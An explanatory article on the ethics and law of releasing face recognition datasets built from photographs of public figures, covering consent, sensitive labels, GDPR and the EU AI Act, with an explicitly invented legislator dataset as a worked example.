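# Releasing datasets with identifiable images of public figures: consent, discrimination and restricted access

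## What these datasets contain and why they use public figures

A face dataset is a collection of photographs of faces that researchers use to build and test face recognition software. Many of the best-known datasets show public figures, who are people with a public role or wide fame, such as politicians, actors and athletes. There is no agreement on exactly who counts as one. Researchers usually take the photographs from the web without asking the people in them, then release the collection so that others can repeat or extend the work. Releasing it raises questions of consent, privacy law and discrimination. One common response is to restrict access to approved applicants who accept conditions.

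A face dataset needs only face images and identities, according to *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), which introduced CASIA-WebFace. An identity is one named person in the dataset, usually with many images. Most releases include more. *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset built at Oxford that contains 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people, with a box around each face, five landmark points, and estimates of head pose and apparent age. Its creators also took ethnicity and family ties from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) presents a dataset that lists a name, an approximate age, a perceived gender, a country of origin and a skin-tone rating for each of 2,545 people. Its creators state in the documentation that, to their knowledge, it contains no sensitive information, which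 is hard to accept because the file pairs names with skin tone.

Many datasets have no demographic labels. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tabulated 13 image datasets and found gender labels in four and ethnicity labels in four. Leaving these labels out protects people less than it seems to, because anyone who has a person's name can look them up. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) matched names from a celebrity list published by Microsoft against fan websites and found an ethnicity label for 41,678 people.

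### How software compares two faces

A face recognition model converts a cropped image of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for different images of the same person. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that converts 112-by-112-pixel crops of Brazilian politicians' faces into lists of 512 numbers.

Developers train face recognition models on photographs sorted by person. They adjust the model to represent photographs of the same person similarly and photographs of different people differently, as *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) describes. This only requires knowing which photographs show the same person, so a serial number would work as well as a name, but names help people find the photographs when they build the dataset.

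The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the lists. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the lists are more alike.

Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. Photograph A of a senator gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), photograph B of the same senator gives (0.8, 0, 0.6), and photograph C of somebody else gives (−0.6, 0.8, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator of the fraction is 1. A and B score 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64, while A and C score −0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would accept A and B as the same person and reject A and C.

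Face verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. Face identification finds which person in a stored collection, called a gallery, an image shows, for example to name a stranger in a crowd photograph. The software compares the new face with every stored one and ranks the results.

The difference between verification and identification matters because errors add up over many comparisons. If a threshold wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000, an impostor passes verification 0.1% of the time. At the same threshold, searching a gallery of 2,000 people for someone who isn't in it produces two false matches on average. Good software still works on very large galleries. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested identification for the US standards agency NIST on 26.6 million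 photographs of 12.3 million people.

Image quality makes a bigger difference than gallery size in the Brazilian results. Diano and colleagues searched video frames of 5,103 politicians against a gallery of 70,861 official portraits. The top match was correct for 99.97% of easy frames, 98.97% of medium ones and 19.10% of hard ones. However, they had sorted the frames by similarity to the official portrait, which partly explains the low accuracy on the hard set. The overall figure of 95.41% is the fairer summary. A named dataset of public figures can also serve as a ready-made gallery for this kind of search.

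### Why public figures

The most obvious reason to use public figures is that there are many photographs of them. For VGGFace2, Cao and colleagues started from a list of 500,000 public figures. Annotators looked at 100 image-search results for each name and kept the name if roughly 90% of the pictures showed one person. After three months, 9,244 names remained, under 2% of the list. The people in such a dataset are therefore a much narrower group than public figures in general, limited to those for whom an image search returns a hundred pictures, nearly all of the same person.

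Many images per person seem to make face recognition more accurate. In a test on 500 people held out from training, a model trained on VGGFace2 misidentified people 3.9% of the time. The error rate was 5.6% for a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection with about ten times as many people but fewer photographs of each. The test images came from the same collection process as VGGFace2, which favours the VGGFace2 model, but that model also beat earlier results on outside benchmarks.

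Celebrities' faces are also easier to label. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* calls crawling random faces and labelling them nearly impossible, whereas the film database IMDb has a page for each celebrity with name, gender, birthday and photographs. A page doesn't show which face in a group picture belongs to whom, so dataset builders use face recognition to match them. In *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation*, Paplhám and Franc (2025) used a Czech and Slovak film database that links each still to the people in it. They averaged the embeddings of each person's profile portraits, compared every face in the still with those averages, and chose the pairing with the best total similarity. They discarded any pair that scored below 0.2 or whose estimated age was far from the true one. This gave names to 1,921,164 of the 3,655,604 faces detected. The other 47% belong to people the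 database didn't list, or to listed people the method missed.

Politicians, unlike most actors, have official records of their traits. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023) used profile images of 3,401 American, British and Canadian legislators from one public website, along with their birth date, gender and party. Diano and colleagues took race from Brazil's election records, where candidates declare it themselves, so researchers don't have to guess ethnicity from a face. Self-declaration doesn't make the labels neutral, and they warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what candidates declare.

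The last reason is the assumption, which few papers argue for, that people in public life have given up some privacy. *Do Facial Trait Correlates with Roll Call Voting in Parliament?* (2021), a study of Ukrainian members of parliament, notes that the photographs are on the parliament's website and concludes that research use raises no privacy concern. Harvey (2021), in *VGG Face*, objects that an earlier Oxford dataset treats celebrity biometrics as a free public commodity. Raji and colleagues take a position between these two, writing that the celebrities in their own dataset had legally opted in to free use of their likeness but had never consented to being in a face recognition benchmark. This seems closer to right, because a portrait on a parliament's website shows visitors what a member looks like, while an embedding of the same portrait lets software find that member in other people's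 photographs.

A better argument for using public figures is that being identified in a dataset doesn't cost them anonymity they had before. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2016) used Flickr photographs of ordinary people because it was hard to collect a million celebrities. In 2019 the *New York Times* showed that account information attached to the images made it trivial to identify some of those people, as *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) recounts.

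### Training, testing and auditing

Training a recogniser takes the most data. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) lists WebFace260M as the largest public collection at the time, with 260 million faces of four million people before cleaning and 42 million faces of two million people after.

Testing takes far less data than training, but the people in the test set must not appear in the training data. VGGFace2 sets aside 8,631 people for training and 500 for testing. Tests also become less useful as scores approach 100%, because it is hard to tell a good model from a better one. In 2015, *Deep Face Recognition*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, reported 98.95% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of news photographs, and Google had already reached 99.63%. When this happens, researchers look for harder material, such as the compressed video in the Brazilian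 benchmark.

An audit measures whether a system makes more errors on some groups than on others, so its dataset needs demographic labels. The dataset can be very small. Following the Gender Shades audit, Raji and colleagues used 80 celebrities, with 20 photographs of each person. There were 20 each of darker-skinned men, darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. That was enough to find that one company's gender classifier was 19 percentage points less accurate on the darker-skinned women than on the lighter-skinned men.

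Someone who says they need a dataset "for research" could therefore mean 1,600 images or 42 million, and may or may not need ethnicity labels. A dataset intended for one use can also serve another. Raji and colleagues point out that their photographs come from a public dataset, so a company facing the audit could train on them.

### Ways to release a dataset

Creators have six broad options:

- Open download: anyone can fetch the images, names and labels.
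- Links only: the creators publish web addresses and face positions, and users fetch the images themselves.
- Altered faces: the creators first change each face so that recognition fails while other information, such as expression, survives.
- Derived data only: the creators publish embeddings, labels or file lists, but no pictures.
- Restricted access: approved applicants get the data after accepting conditions.
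- No release: the creators publish their findings and keep the data.

Releases often mix these approaches. The Oxford dataset that Harvey criticises contains only links, for copyright reasons according to its licence. Paplhám and Franc describe a release of links, names, birth years and embeddings. Diano and colleagues share their data on request for academic use only, and they blurred every face in the video frames except the politician's.

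"Derived data" covers things with very different risks. *MICo-150K* (2025), an image-composition dataset, withholds its celebrity photographs and offers only metadata and selection indices. Wei and colleagues release identity keys and filenames, which are useless to anyone who doesn't already hold the source datasets. Publishing an embedding with a name attached, however, is best treated as publishing the person's face. Embeddings from two separately trained models can't be compared directly, but they can be aligned. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) first matched faces across two such models without alignment and got the right person 0.20% of the time. They then used 70% of the people to calculate a rotation that aligns one model's embeddings with the other's, and accuracy on the remaining 30% rose to 99.62%. For two general-purpose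 image models not trained to recognise faces, accuracy rose from 0.17% to 87.16%.

### An invented dataset of legislators

As a worked example, this section uses an invented dataset of 100,000 photographs, 50 of each of 2,000 legislators. The labels give each legislator's name, party, gender and self-declared ethnicity. Some photographs also show unnamed bystanders, such as aides or members of the public.

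Wei and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 99,928 images of 2,069 people. *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images* (2019) describes a dataset of 296,461 Facebook images of 319 members of the US Congress. *A Cluster-Matching-Based Method for Video Face Recognition* (2020) describes one of 9,003 images of 513 Brazilian deputies, collected in order to recognise them in video.

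The invented dataset is too small to train a leading recogniser from scratch, but it would make a good test set. Fifty photographs of one person form 1,225 pairs, so the collection yields 2.45 million same-person pairs for verification. Its gender and ethnicity labels would also make it suitable for an audit. It could serve as a gallery too. If each legislator's 50 embeddings were averaged into one list of 512 numbers, all 2,000 people would fit into a file of about four megabytes, small enough to email.

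The dataset's creators have to decide whether all 2,000 legislators belong in it, what, if anything, the legislators have agreed to, and whether the law allows the collection. They also have to estimate what harm or discrimination could follow and decide whether to alter or withhold the faces. Finally, they have to decide who may have the data and for what purposes, and plan how to respond if a legislator asks to be removed after copies have spread.

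## Deciding who may be included and what they have agreed to

Being a public figure is not the same as agreeing to be in a dataset, but dataset creators often assume that public figures have consented.

### Office, fame and the photograph itself

A common European definition of a public figure comes from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's resolution *Right to privacy* (1998). It covers people who hold public office or use public resources and, more broadly, everyone with a role in public life, whether in politics, business, the arts, sport or any other field. Read literally, the definition includes a newspaper columnist or the head of a small charity.

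Holding office is a narrower test and the easiest to check, because parliaments publish lists of their members. Another reason to use it is that voters need to judge the people who use power on their behalf. Politicians have the lowest expectation of privacy of any public figures, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on Safeguarding Privacy in the Media*, and civil servants don't invite the same scrutiny. Doherty, in *Politicians as a Species of "Public Figure" and the Right to Privacy*, concludes from human rights case law that public status has only a limited effect on the privacy a person can expect, though the effect is broader for politicians. He adds that the reasons for treating politicians differently also apply to other people who wield power, so a test based on office alone leaves out some of them.

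Fame is harder to use as a criterion. Under the Council of Europe's guidance for journalists, a person's status depends on whether they have entered public debate, and it matters little whether the public knows them. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1976, when it held that a wealthy heir's wife wasn't a public figure for libel purposes because she had no special prominence in society's affairs and hadn't pushed herself into a controversy. European data protection authorities use a different test. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, they count some business people and members of regulated professions as having a role in public life, but reserve "public figure" for those whose role brings some media exposure.

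The third test is whether the photograph relates to the person's public role. In one case before the European Court of Human Rights, a journalist had used a politician's portrait from a parliament's website to illustrate an article about salaries the politician had allegedly received unlawfully. The Council of Europe gives this as an example of acceptable reuse. The court reached a different decision on pictures of Princess Caroline of Hanover playing sport, finding that they violated her privacy. She is a public figure, but she holds no office and the pictures contributed nothing to public debate.

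The office test works best for choosing people, and the photograph test for choosing among their pictures. However, courts and regulators developed these tests mainly for the press, where a contribution to public debate can justify publishing without consent. A face recognition dataset rarely contributes to a debate about anyone in it. Someone who passes the tests can therefore be considered for inclusion, but the question of consent remains open.

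### How MS-Celeb-1M chose its celebrities

In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) selected people for Microsoft's dataset of the same name by fame, measured by how often each person occurred on the web. They started with the entries for real people in Freebase, a database of more than 50 million topics, left out anyone whose appearance was unknown, and kept the top million. For the first 100,000, they downloaded about 100 images each from search engines, which produced a training set of about 10 million images that they didn't clean by hand.

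The ranking had no minimum score. More than 90% of the million people appeared in fewer than 30 web documents, so even the person ranked 100,000th, the last to have training images, was below that number. Guo and colleagues call people with few mentions, such as one to ten in total, "tail celebrities".

They also made sure that some of these people were in the test set. They set each person's chance of selection in proportion to

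*f*′ = *f*^(1/√5)

where *f* is the number of documents that mention the person. The exponent is about 0.447. If selection had followed *f* itself, someone with a million mentions would have been about 33,000 times as likely to be chosen as someone with 30. With the exponent, they were about 105 times as likely. As a result, roughly a quarter of the people in the test set came from the bottom 90% of the list. The aim was to reward software that could recognise as many of the million as possible. The researchers spent hundreds of hours labelling about 30,000 candidate test images, but they were checking whether each image showed the named person, not whether that person was a celebrity.

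In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey (2021) searched the Wikipedia descriptions of the people in the dataset for the word "journalist" and found 798 people with 69,219 images, or about 87 each. The dataset also contained 107 images of the cryptologist Bruce Schneier, 104 of the film-maker Laura Poitras and 101 of the women's rights activist Manal al-Sharif. Other critics of surveillance, including the academic Shoshana Zuboff and the digital rights activist Jillian York, were on the million-name list but had no images in the release. Leaving out their images gave them little protection, because other researchers could use the list to decide whom to search for. One group linked to the Chinese company SenseTime used it to collect about seven million images of another 285,000 people.

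*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes the journalists and privacy advocates as non-public persons. It is hard to describe Schneier and Poitras that way, because they take part in public debate and so are public figures by the Council of Europe's test. Their real grievance is that nobody asked them before including them. The people with a handful of mentions have a much better claim to be private individuals.

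### Whether public figures have already agreed

Some researchers still assume that people in public life have given up some privacy. *FBHM* (2026), which introduces a dataset of hateful memes, defends its use of stock photographs by arguing that the photo site's licence permits it and that anyone shown is either a public figure or unidentifiable.

The assumption rests on the argument that people enter public life knowing that others will photograph and discuss them, and that a dataset only gathers pictures anyone could already see in newspapers and on official websites. The argument has some support in the Parliamentary Assembly's resolution, under which public figures must accept that their position, which many of them chose, puts more pressure on their privacy. It is most convincing for politicians, who put their own pictures on posters.

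Public figures still have a right to privacy, even though it is under more pressure. The Council of Europe advises that people keep this right even if they have given interviews or cooperated with the press in the past, and that they may object to others recording, keeping or reproducing their image. People also publicise their image for particular purposes. A candidate who puts her face on a poster for voters hasn't agreed to help strangers' software recognise her outside a clinic. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) similarly doubts that having a public social media profile amounts to consent to appear in a public dataset for years to come. Even people who agree to be in a dataset haven't agreed to every possible use of it.

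The argument therefore covers only uses connected with the public role, such as software that labels recordings of parliamentary debates with the speakers' names. Training a general face recogniser falls outside it, because that doesn't help voters learn how a politician uses power.

### A photographer's licence is not the subject's consent

Copyright usually belongs to the photographer, and a licence records what the copyright owner allows others to do with the picture. The person in the picture is not normally involved in granting that licence. For example, someone can upload party photographs under a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets others reuse a work, without telling any of the guests.

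Researchers still confuse copyright licences with consent. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), a paper about explaining the decisions of image classifiers, states that its human participants gave informed consent to publication. To support this, it says that the faces in one dataset came from Flickr under Creative Commons licences. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) calls it a misconception that such a licence implies the subject's consent. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) adds that fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, also concerns only copyright.

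IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs under Creative Commons licences. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the people who uploaded the photographs nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset. In *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*, Harvey (2021) advises people to stop using these licences for pictures of people, because they offer no meaningful protection.

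Sometimes the licence itself is doubtful. According to *VGG Face*, the licence file for the older Oxford dataset describes the images as Creative Commons material, although many are copyrighted photographs from stock agencies. Creators should record who permitted the copying of each photograph and what the person shown has agreed to. A parliament may be able to permit the copying of an official portrait, but only the member shown can consent to being included in the dataset.

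### What each kind of consent requires

| | What creators do first | What the person does | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Explain the data, the uses and the risks | Agrees to those uses | The person stays out |
| Broad consent | Explain the limits on future uses that nobody can yet list | Agrees to anything within those limits | The person stays out |
| Opt-out | Tell each person and provide a working way to object | Objects, if they want to | The person goes in |
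| No consent | Nothing | Nothing | The person goes in |

Informed consent has to come before collection. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* makes this point about IBM, whose promises to the people in its Diversity in Faces dataset came after their images had been collected. Consent also holds only as long as others respect its terms. The volunteers in three older laboratory datasets, JAFFE, CK and FERET, had consented on conditions that included a ban on redistribution. The paper complains that the artists behind *Excavating AI*, a well-known critique of image datasets, nevertheless used a JAFFE photograph as their web page's icon without permission.

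An opt-out takes less work than opt-in consent, but notifying people is difficult. Raji and colleagues, who built CelebSET, the audit dataset of 80 celebrities described earlier, write that opt-in consent would be ideal but that their subjects were "effectively unreachable". They considered an opt-out close to meaningless because many of the celebrities might never learn that they were in the dataset. They also worried that removing people would change the benchmark and make results from different years hard to compare.

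Their candour is unusual, but the first claim is doubtful. These people were among the most photographed in the source data, and most presumably have agents. The creators could have written to 80 agents, though many might not have replied. The objection to opt-out is sound wherever creators don't contact people individually. The concern about changing results is also valid, but numbered versions would mostly address it.

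### A benchmark built on consent

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony's AI research division created it to measure whether image software works equally well for different groups, and asked everyone pictured for consent.

Sony hired data vendors, who recruited adults online to submit pictures of themselves. According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025) in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, the vendors had to tell recruits that Sony would share their photographs and personal details publicly and that strangers might misuse them for deepfakes or fake dating profiles. Recruits had to pass a short English test because all the forms were in English. Residents of mainland China and four US states couldn't take part. Sony also barred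 the vendors from paying people to recruit their friends, so that nobody would feel pressured to sign. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

Anyone in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony commits to handling requests within 30 days, then publishes a new version and emails every user asking them to delete the old one. It also tries to replace the withdrawn images so that the dataset keeps its size and diversity. Withdrawal can't undo publications or software that other people have already produced from the data, and participants accept this when they sign. They also agree to later uses by organisations that nobody can name at the time, so their informed consent is, to a large extent, also broad consent.

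The results show that a dataset like this is useful. Xiang and colleagues tested three face verification models and found all of them less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns. They traced the gap to greater variation in hairstyle, which suggests making the models more robust to changes in hair instead of collecting more women's faces. They also tested BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures. Asked a neutral question about someone's occupation, it sometimes answered "drug dealer" or "thief".

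Collecting images with consent was expensive. The photographs cost $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project. Of the 28,703 images collected, the team rejected 5,855, a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms.

Payment also attracted fraud, since people could submit photographs of somebody else. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then picked 400 of the remaining people at random and searched for their pictures online. They found matches for 14 people, or 3.5%. A match doesn't prove fraud, because people may submit pictures they have already posted. Still, if the rate is similar among those the team didn't search for, several dozen people in FHIBE may never have agreed to be included.

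FHIBE's photographs are also less varied than those in large collections taken from the web, and models score better on it for many tasks, so it is probably an easier test. Its terms forbid training, except for methods that detect or reduce bias, and it would be far too small to train a leading recogniser anyway. It can replace a dataset of public figures in many bias audits and some tests of face verification, but not in testing whether software recognises politicians in video of a debate.

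### Asking office-holders

Legislators are much easier to reach than Sony's participants. They have public offices, staff and published addresses, and writing to 2,000 of them is a small job compared with collecting 100,000 photographs. They can also easily refuse, because they don't depend on the researchers for money.

Getting answers is difficult. If 30% of the legislators in the invented dataset agreed, 600 people and 30,000 photographs would remain. The photographs would still form 735,000 same-person pairs, plenty for a verification test. The loss would matter more for an audit. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 legislators belong to a small ethnic minority and 30% of them agree. That leaves 18 people, slightly fewer than the 20 in each CelebSET group. Those who agree may also differ from those who don't, for example if one party is more suspicious of surveillance and its members mostly refuse.

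A reasonable compromise for sitting legislators is to ask for consent, send a reminder, and then include anyone who hasn't refused. A personal letter addresses the objection that people never learn about the dataset, although an assistant may be the only one who reads it. Silence still isn't consent, and the documentation shouldn't call it that. Including people who don't reply is defensible only for uses close to their public role or for testing software, and only if the law permits it. For training a general recogniser, creators should include only people who say yes.

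### Bystanders, minors and people who have left public life

A person does not become a public figure by appearing in a photograph with one. The Council of Europe gives a public figure's relatives and friends more privacy than the public figure, and asks for particular care with children. Many of the pictures in search results for public figures include companions. One photograph in the older Oxford dataset, for example, shows the comedian John Oliver with his wife at a White House event. For FHIBE, Sony required signed consent from any second person who posed in a picture, and used an image-generating model to paint over everyone else. Staff then checked each image by hand. For a dataset of single faces, it is simpler to crop tightly and discard the rest of the picture.

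A person's age when photographed matters as well as their age today. CelebSET lacks children, which Raji and colleagues attribute to legal restrictions on exposing a child online, but they estimate that the youngest subject was 14 when the photograph appeared. MS-Celeb-1M included a picture said to show Steve Jobs in high school, decades before the dataset was released. He had no public role at that age. A sensible rule is to exclude current minors altogether and to drop every photograph taken when its subject was under 18, however famous they later became.

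Former politicians are harder to decide on. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Article 29 Working Party Issues Guidelines on Implementation of "Google Spain" Judgment* lists criteria that European data protection authorities drew up in 2014 for when people can have results removed from searches for their name. They include whether the person plays a role in public life and whether the information is up to date. Searching by face deserves at least the same caution, since it can let a stranger learn someone's name from their face. Using old portraits doesn't remove this risk. Harvey describes a dataset of 2,000 celebrities that researchers built so that software could recognise people despite large age differences.

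Public interest in people who held high office lasts longer. After François Mitterrand's death, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a book about his health as French president served the public interest. A member who served a single term 15 years ago and now teaches in a school has a much stronger claim to be left out. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but excluding people one full parliamentary term after they leave office is a clear rule, with an exception for those who have moved to another prominent public role.

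### Whom to drop from the legislator dataset

Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 invented legislators still sit in parliament and 200 left more than a term ago. Of those 200, 50 have become party leaders, mayors or regular political commentators. The other 150 have returned to private life, so the creators should remove them and their 7,500 photographs unless they agree to stay in the dataset.

The 1,850 people who remain pass the test of office or have a comparable public role, but some of their photographs fail the photograph test. Suppose 6,000 show legislators at home, on holiday or at family events, and another 500 show them before they turned 18. Removing these leaves 86,000 photographs, about 46 per person. They still form roughly two million same-person pairs, so the dataset loses little as a verification test. The creators should then crop out or remove the aides and members of the public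 in the rest.

Next, the creators should write to all 1,850 people, explaining the labels as well as the photographs. A legislator who declared an ethnicity to an election authority did so for the election, and may accept a photograph in the dataset but not that label. The creators should remove anyone who objects, without requiring a reason. They should record whether everyone else agreed or didn't reply, so that they can later limit some uses to the people who agreed.

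## Checking what the law allows

Writing to everyone in a dataset is good practice, and in the European Union it is usually a legal duty too. The main law there is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever they process the data. It can also apply to organisations elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, though it is unclear whether collecting portraits counts as monitoring. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* cites the GDPR as the reason the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group, no longer provides a well-known set of parliamentarians' photographs.

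### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A photograph labelled with a legislator's name qualifies, and replacing the name with a serial number makes little difference when the face is well known. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice accepted that data without names may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. That reasoning probably doesn't apply to legislators' portraits, because anyone can identify them with an image search.

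Biometric data is a narrower category with stricter rules. A photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow the unique identification of the person. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, gives the example of extracting facial features from a picture to measure them. Computing an embedding is processing of this kind.

Many creators compute embeddings before release because they use face recognition to check that each picture shows the right person. A team that checks every picture by eye and publishes only photographs arguably never processes biometric data, although the people who download the dataset will.

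Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats both face verification and face identification as covered. It is less clear whether Article 9 covers training a face recognition model. The developer wants better software and may not care who is in the pictures, but the model learns by telling those particular people apart. It is safer to assume that Article 9 applies.

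### Choosing a legal basis

Anyone who processes personal data also needs one of six legal bases, and three of them are realistic for a dataset.

Consent requires a statement or another clear affirmative action, so a legislator who ignores a letter asking for it hasn't consented. The second basis is a task carried out in the public interest, which suits many public universities, but EU or national law has to provide for the task. The third is legitimate interests, which companies and private institutes can use but public authorities can't use for their official tasks. It requires a genuine interest, processing necessary for that interest, and a judgement that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

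Creators may find necessity the hardest part to prove. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on Meta's practice of combining its users' data with records of their visits to other websites. According to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the processing had to be strictly necessary, and the national court had to check whether less intrusive means would work just as well. Sony's FHIBE dataset has shown that researchers can run some bias audits with volunteers, so anyone who wants to build one from photographs of people who never agreed would have to explain why volunteers wouldn't do. This is easier to explain for a test of whether software recognises politicians in debate footage.

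### Why ethnicity and party labels raise the bar

Besides biometrics, Article 9's prohibition covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A legislator's party reveals political opinions, so a spreadsheet of names, parties and ethnicities would need an Article 9 exception even without photographs. Gender is not on the list, although it is a protected trait in discrimination law.

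The Court of Justice reads the list of sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian rule that made public certain officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names. It held that publishing a name that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counted as processing sensitive data. Under the Meta ruling, the test is similarly whether the processing allows sensitive information to be revealed.

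Taken literally, the GDPR's definition of sensitive data would cover a photograph of a woman in a headscarf or of a man at a political party's rally. But according to its preamble, photographs should not always be treated as sensitive data. It is therefore unclear whether unlabelled photographs count, but a dataset with a column for ethnicity clearly contains sensitive data.

### What a person has "manifestly made public"

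One exception in Article 9 covers data that the person has manifestly made public. The Court of Justice has limited this exception in two rulings, so it may not cover everything that creators of public-figure datasets collect.

Under the Meta ruling, users who enter information on other websites or click buttons such as "Like" make that information manifestly public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand, knowing the facts, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. Merely visiting a website doesn't make information manifestly public.

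The second case came from the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In its 2024 ruling, available on EUR-Lex, the court held that his remark didn't authorise a social network to process other data about his orientation. The BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads* explains that the court left the Austrian courts to decide whether the remark was manifestly public. A legislator's speech about her faith therefore doesn't entitle researchers to collect other evidence of her religion.

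Party is the easiest label to justify, because candidates choose to stand for a party and want voters to know it. Ethnicity is harder to justify. If a candidate declares her ethnicity on an election form and the authority publishes it, she has arguably made it public only if she knew it would be published. The case is weaker still for a label taken from Wikipedia, as in VGGFace2, or from a fan website, since somebody else may have published the information.

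The exception probably doesn't cover embeddings either. The European Data Protection Board says that a person who makes a photograph public hasn't also made public the biometric data that software can extract from it. The Board wrote this in guidance for the police, who work under a separate law with a similar exception.

### The research provisions

The GDPR restricts research less than most other purposes. An organisation that already holds personal data may reuse it for scientific research without breaching the rule against incompatible purposes, and may keep it for longer. This helps a parliament that wants to study its own portrait archive. But under the usual interpretation, researchers who copy the portraits from its website become new data controllers (those who decide why and how to process the data), so they need their own legal basis.

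Sensitive data also needs the research exception in Article 9, which applies only alongside an EU or national law that provides safeguards. What is allowed therefore depends on the country. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets researchers process sensitive data without consent if the research requires it and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. However, the Act allows publication of personal data only with consent or where it is indispensable for presenting findings about events of contemporary history. A face dataset is unlikely to meet the second condition, so German researchers could be allowed to build a dataset that they can't publish openly without consent.

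The GDPR requires member states to make exemptions for academic expression where needed to protect free speech, and these exemptions vary by country. Some countries also have portrait laws. Germany's, which dates from 1907, generally requires the subject's consent to distribute a portrait. It has an exception for figures of contemporary history, which depends on the purpose and on the subject's interests.

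### Telling the people in the dataset

Article 14 of the GDPR covers personal data that doesn't come from the person it describes. The dataset's creators must identify themselves to each person and explain what the data is for, which legal basis they rely on, what kinds of data they hold, where it came from and who will receive it. They must also explain the person's rights, including the rights to object and to complain to a regulator. They must do this within one month of obtaining the data, or by the time they first disclose it to someone else if that comes sooner. Creators who notify people just before release, a year after downloading the images, would miss the deadline.

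The GDPR makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it mentions research in particular. Its preamble lists the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards as relevant. Microsoft might have invoked the exception for many of the 100,000 people with training images in MS-Celeb-1M, although it would still have had to publish the information. A team that has images of 2,000 legislators and their office addresses has little chance of relying on the exception.

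Expense alone may not excuse an organisation from informing people individually. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined the company Bisnode about €220,000 because it had put a notice on its website instead of writing to millions of business owners. A court later upheld the duty to inform those still in business, but told the authority to reconsider the amount of the fine.

People can also demand erasure in some cases, such as when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis applies. Creators who have made the data public must then take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies about the request. A research exception lets creators refuse if erasure would seriously impair the research, but removing one of 1,850 legislators would rarely do that.

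### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems, whereas the GDPR regulates data. Two of the Act's bans, both in force since February 2025, concern face datasets. The maximum fine for violating them is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission explains that scraping is targeted, and so falls outside the ban, if the tool collects images only of specific people or of a group defined in advance. The ban also doesn't cover scraping done without an AI system.

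The guidelines exempt databases for training or testing models if the people in them aren't identified, which doesn't help a dataset that names everyone. They also say the ban can cover a database with other purposes, as long as it could be used for recognition. The legislator dataset could easily serve as a recognition gallery, so its creators would do better to argue that their scraping was targeted. They started from a list of office-holders, a clear example of a group defined in advance. Microsoft's list of a million people was also defined in advance, but it was so broad that the search could hardly be called targeted. The guidelines aren't binding, and the courts could read the ban differently.

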